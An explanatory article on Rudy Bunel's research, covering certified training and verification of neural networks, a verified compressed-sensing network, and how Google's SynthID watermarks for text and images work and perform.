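Fan and Li had already used the formula in 2021 as a baseline with α fixed at 0.5, and Gowal and colleagues had mixed the interval loss with the ordinary one. De Palma and Bunel's team instead tuned α for each problem. On CIFAR-10, the best value was about 0.5 for changes of 8/255. It was between 0.001 and 0.01 for changes of 2/255, presumably because branch and bound works better on small changes, so training has to do less to make the network verifiable.

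They tried two other ways of mixing, one that averages the score differences before computing the loss and one that multiplies powers of the two losses. With careful tuning, all three performed about the same, and about as well as SABR, an earlier method that computes intervals only in a small region around an attacked image. This supports their claim that the freedom to adjust the mixture matters more than the exact formula. The experiments also showed that a loss closer to the true worst case often did not produce a better network, as researchers had assumed it would.

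For changes of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the version that averages score differences reached 63.78% verified accuracy (100% minus verified error) and 80.09% ordinary accuracy, compared with 56.18% and 68.06% for interval training alone. For changes of 8/255, mixing helped verified accuracy much less. The weighted average reached 35.44%, against 34.97% for intervals alone, though ordinary accuracy rose from 48.94% to 53.35%. De Palma and colleagues followed common practice in the field by choosing their settings on the same images they used for the final scores, which probably inflates all such figures slightly.

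### Verified accuracy in 2026

Recent methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the new network learns to imitate. In February 2026 De Palma, by then at the London School of Economics, trained the new network to copy the teacher's internal features. In June, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained it to copy the teacher's output probabilities while keeping the interval loss separate. The table shows ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, followed by verified accuracy.

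| Training method | Changes of 2/255 | Changes of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 70.16%, 50.02% | 49.49%, 32.04% |
| Averaged score differences, De Palma and colleagues, 2023 | 80.09%, 63.78% | 53.71%, 35.27% |
| Copied features, De Palma, 2026 | 81.59%, 64.43% | 55.18%, 35.05% |
| Copied probabilities, Melis and colleagues, 2026 | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% |

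Verified accuracy for the larger changes has risen by less than four points since 2018, mostly because interval training is now better tuned. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, that 2018 method reaches 35.28% by itself. The best result they list for these changes, 40.39%, comes from SortNet, a 2022 design that does not use ReLUs. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation here.

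Networks that can be verified are still less accurate on ordinary images. De Palma's teacher network for changes of 8/255 classified 78.16% of unaltered images correctly, while its student classified only 55.13% correctly. The teacher was also more accurate under a standard set of strong attacks, at 41.62% compared with 36.80%. But with up to ten minutes per image, the verifier certified the student on 35.8% of the first 500 test images and the teacher on none.

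### A task specified in full

These tests all concern small changes to images, but Bunel also worked on verifying other properties. In 2021 he was fifth of eight authors, including Dvijotham, Stanforth, Gowal and Kumar, on a framework for verifying specifications about probabilities. In 2024 he was third of six on a method for certifying the errors of physics-informed networks, which approximate solutions to differential equations.

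*Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (2024) went furthest, with a specification that covers the whole task. Bunel, Dvijotham and Kumar contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with De Palma and Stanforth. Compressed sensing recovers a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries, which is possible if most entries are zero. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. In the largest problems, the signal has 50 entries, exactly five of them non-zero. The network receives the measurements and gives each entry a score. For every allowed signal, the score must be positive if the entry is non-zero and negative if it is zero. Once the positions of the non-zero entries are known, solving linear equations gives their values.

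There are 2,118,760 ways to place five non-zero entries among 50 (the paper's figure of about 2.1 billion is a thousand times too high). The verifier bounds the scores for a whole group of placements at once instead of checking them one by one. If the bound is too loose, it splits the group by choosing the next non-zero position. If all five positions are fixed and the bound is still too loose, it splits the ranges of the values.

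The team proved that every network they tested was correct, for signals of 30, 40 and 50 entries. Each proof took between seconds and hours, with fewer measurements leading to longer times. Once verified, one of the networks for 50 entries needed only 0.27 milliseconds on a GPU to find the positions in a new signal. The team believed these were the first networks that an automatic verifier had proved correct on a precisely defined computational task.

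They also compared a verified network with basis pursuit, a standard method, on signals of 30 entries with 15 measurements. By searching, they found a signal that basis pursuit recovers wrongly. The network had an advantage because its training and proof assumed that every non-zero entry is at least 0.5, which basis pursuit does not assume. When some measurements were reduced to a yes or no, proofs became so slow that the team used signals of only 15 entries.

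The guarantee assumes exact measurements and a known number of non-zero entries. It also covers only one set of measurement weights, so changing the weights or the size of the problem means training and verifying a new network. A problem with fifty entries is also small compared with a digit image, which has 784 pixels. A larger obstacle is that most uses, unlike compressed sensing, have no exact definition of the right answer for every possible input. For example, nobody can define exactly which images show an 8.

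## Watermarking research and present role

In October 2024, Sumanth Dathathri and others at Google DeepMind published *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* in *Nature*, with Bunel among its 24 authors. The paper describes SynthID-Text, which puts a hidden watermark in text generated by Google's chatbot Gemini. A year later, Bunel was a core contributor to a paper on SynthID-Image, the version for images. He had worked with several of these researchers before. Robert Stanforth and Pushmeet Kohli, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, were also co-authors on his verification papers, and Sven Gowal, who led the image project, was first author of the interval training paper.

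### How SynthID-Text chooses a word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one at random, so that likelier tokens come up more often. SynthID-Text changes only the way the model makes this random pick. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, use the example of a model completing "My favorite tropical fruit is", with probabilities of 50% for mango, 30% for lychee, 15% for papaya and 5% for durian. The choice then takes four steps:

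1. Combine the last few tokens with a secret key to produce a seed, a number that nobody can predict without the key.
2. Use the seed to give every token a score of 0 or 1, at even odds, for each round of a tournament.
3. Draw the candidates from the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed. Mango will fill about half the places.
4. Pair off the candidates. The one with the higher score goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. Repeat with the winners and the next round's scores until one token is left.

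A tournament of 30 rounds would need more than a billion candidates. A program can get the same result by adjusting the probabilities directly, using a formula given in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026). In each round, a token with probability p and score g gets the new probability

p · (1 + g − r),

where r is the total probability of all the tokens that score 1. Suppose the key gives mango and papaya a 1 and the other two a 0. Then r is 0.65, mango rises from 50% to 67.5% and papaya from 15% to 20.25%, while lychee falls to 10.5% and durian to 1.75%. Another seed would favour other fruits. Averaged over all seeds, g and r are both 0.5, so the changes cancel out and each token keeps its original probability. For this reason the watermark need not make the text worse.

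### Why predictable text carries a weaker mark

A detector with the key can recompute the scores of every token in a text and average them. Text written without the key averages about 0.5, and the tournament raises the average for watermarked text.

A single round with two candidates shows by how much. If the candidates are different tokens, their scores are equally likely to be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. The winner scores 0 in the first case and 1 in the other three, so its expected score is 0.75. If both candidates are the same token, they share one score and the round changes nothing, which leaves the expected score at 0.5. When the candidates coincide with probability c, the expected score is therefore

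0.75(1 − c) + 0.5c = 0.75 − 0.25c.

The value of c is the sum of the squared probabilities. For the four fruits it is 0.365, and the expected score is 0.659. If the model gives the next token a probability of 99%, c is about 0.98 and the expected score is only 0.505, almost the same as for unmarked text. The mark is weak in predictable passages because the key can rarely change which token is selected. When a model reproduces a memorised text and only one token is possible at each step, there is no mark.

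Later rounds add less because candidates coincide more often, on average, after every round, according to *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026). After the first round in the example, mango has 67.5% of the probability, c has risen to 0.508, and the expected score in the second round is 0.623.

A longer text makes up for a weak mark, because its average varies less by chance. Omidi and colleagues derived the threshold that the average must exceed for the detector to flag only 1% of unmarked texts. With 30 rounds, their threshold is 0.521 for a text of 100 tokens and 0.511 for one of 400.

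They also quote the main result from the original tests, in which SynthID-Text detected 85% of marked 400-token texts written by Gemma-7B, a small Google model, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The best earlier method detected 73%. The detector used a Bayesian score rather than the plain average. This score estimates the probability that a text is watermarked, and it must first be trained on marked and unmarked examples. Omidi and colleagues proved that extra rounds eventually make the plain average worse at detection, whereas the Bayesian score levels off. However, the Bayesian score takes much more computation, and *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a competing watermark, rejects it partly because it depends on the distribution of the data. The TextSeal evaluation instead used an average that gives more weight to the early rounds. Omidi and colleagues also found that an outsider can weaken a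 watermark if the detector relies on the plain average.

### The Gemini experiment

Google tested with real users whether watermarking affected the quality of Gemini's answers. It randomly sent some requests to the ordinary model and others to a watermarked one, over 20 million interactions in all, according to Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content*. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between the two. In a separate test, a small group of people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side for qualities such as helpfulness, grammar and factual accuracy, and their judgments also showed no significant difference. A thumbs-up is a crude measure of quality, but with so many interactions even a small drop in satisfaction should have been visible.

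Google released the code in October 2024 so other developers could use it in their own models. Kohli told Axios (*Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024) that a watermark should preserve meaning and quality, give accurate results, and run at large scale without much computation. Earlier that year, Google DeepMind (2024) had cautioned that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet". Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University who did not work on SynthID, told Science News Explores that one limitation is that output from other models will have no watermark to find.

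### How SynthID-Image works

SynthID-Text adds its watermark while the model generates text, whereas SynthID-Image adds one to a finished image. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and returns a nearly identical one that contains the watermark. The decoder reports whether a given image contains the watermark, without needing the original image or the prompt.

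Training looks for an encoder f and a decoder g that minimise the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is an image, τ is a random everyday edit such as cropping or compression, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a mark after an edit, and the second for finding a mark that isn't there. The condition keeps d, the difference a viewer would perceive, below a limit ε. Raising the limit makes the mark easier for the decoder to detect but also more visible.

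The formula requires good results only on average, unlike the specifications in Bunel's verification work. Gowal and colleagues also discuss a worst-case version, which covers people who deliberately try to fool the decoder. This version requires adversarial training, and they regard the problem as largely unsolved, so they aimed for robustness only against attackers with limited information and computing power.

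The team used a separate encoder to add the mark because it works with all of Google's image generators, and Google uses many and keeps replacing them. The alternative, building the mark into the generator, can avoid any loss of quality. The team wanted marking to add less than 10% to image generation time. The decoder also had to be fast, because they expected it to run far more often than the encoder, on much of what people share online.

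The mark can carry a payload, a hidden message that helps identify which model or customer produced the image. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, stores 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. A separate part of the system detects the mark, so a user can tell that an image is watermarked even if the message is damaged.

### Tests of visibility and detection

Image quality was the hardest requirement to measure. During development, team members viewed each image beside its watermarked copy and tried to identify the copy. They aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing, even though they had learned what their own watermarks looked like. They paid special attention to logos, pixel art, black-and-white photographs and other images with few places to hide a change.

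For the published comparison, outside raters checked single images for visible flaws, giving 10,000 ratings for each watermarking method. SynthID-O added the fewest flaws. Two rival methods scored well on standard automatic measures of image quality but poorly with the raters, which supports the team's decision to rely on human judgment.

The detection test used 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit. Gowal and colleagues set each decoder's threshold so that it falsely flagged 0.1% of unmarked images, averaged over the harshest edits. The table shows the share of marked images detected by SynthID-O, Meta's WAM and StegaStamp, a method from 2020. WAM had the best overall score of the methods compared with SynthID-O.

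| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, at random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | about 72.5% |
| All, at full strength | 99.72% | 83.37% | about 66.7% |
| Rotations, crops and similar, at full strength | 99.97% | 76.04% | about 15.6% |
| Several edits combined, at full strength | 98.06% | 55.96% | about 27.5% |
| Added noise, at full strength | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |

SynthID-O's lead comes mostly from edits that move or combine things, since StegaStamp and WAM had perfect scores on noise. StegaStamp left the most visible flaws of any method. Google made these measurements of its own product, using edits its team selected and tuned. SynthID-O is not the version Google uses internally.

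A false alarm rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 wrong results for every million unmarked images. For real decisions, the team recommends comparing the decoder's score for a new image with its scores for images known to be unmarked. If none of 999 such images scores as high as the new one, the chance of such a result for an unmarked image is at most 1 in 1,000. This guarantee holds only if the known images are representative of what people upload. The team can make the same comparison with marked images and let the system decline to answer when the evidence is unclear.

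### Removal and forgery

Gowal and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out attacks that remove the mark from an AI-generated image or forge one to make a genuine photograph look artificial. They aim to make such attacks difficult and expensive. They train the system against known kinds of manipulation, tie each mark to the content of its image so that it is hard to transfer to another image, and suggest limiting how often outsiders can query the detector. Google could also keep a compact record of each image it generates and accept a mark only if the image matches a record, but storing these records costs money and a larger database produces more false matches.

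Some mistakes would be hard to reverse, because Google can update the decoder at any time but cannot change the marks in images that people have already downloaded. Each new encoder therefore adds a version that the decoder has to recognise.

### SynthID in 2026

By October 2025, Google had watermarked over ten billion images and video frames, and only selected testers could use its detection service. A year later the total exceeded 180 billion images and videos, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The first figure counts individual video frames, so the two totals don't give an exact growth rate.

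Google opened the detector to everyone on October 7, 2026. Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that most people previously had to check files through Gemini or OpenAI's website. The new site checks images, video and audio, but not text. It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page lists Apple as joining soon. OpenAI's inclusion is a change from 2025, when Gowal and colleagues noted that the company had announced an invisible watermark but not released one.

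Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that failing to detect a watermark does not prove that a person made the file. The file may come from a generator that does not use SynthID, or someone may have removed the mark. A positive result is much stronger evidence, but it covers files edited with AI as well as those created by AI from scratch. Google also bars bulk queries, a type of restriction the 2025 paper had suggested.

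Gowal and colleagues had already written that SynthID-Image could not solve misinformation or impersonation by itself. They wanted all the major companies to mark their output and to combine watermarks with C2PA, an industry standard that attaches a record of origin to a file. These records are easily removed, often by accident, but a watermark stays in the image.

### Bunel's latest documented position

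The SynthID-Image paper gives Bunel's affiliation as Google DeepMind in October 2025, the latest date for which his position is documented. It lists him as one of nine core contributors, a category separate from other contributors and support staff. The core contributors appear in random order, so his second place does not indicate his share of the work. The paper does not give his job title or the parts of the system he worked on.

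Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli* page lists SynthID among the achievements of Kohli's AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives Unit. Bunel may belong to that unit, but his work on SynthID does not prove it, because people from Google Research, Google Cloud and YouTube also worked on the project.
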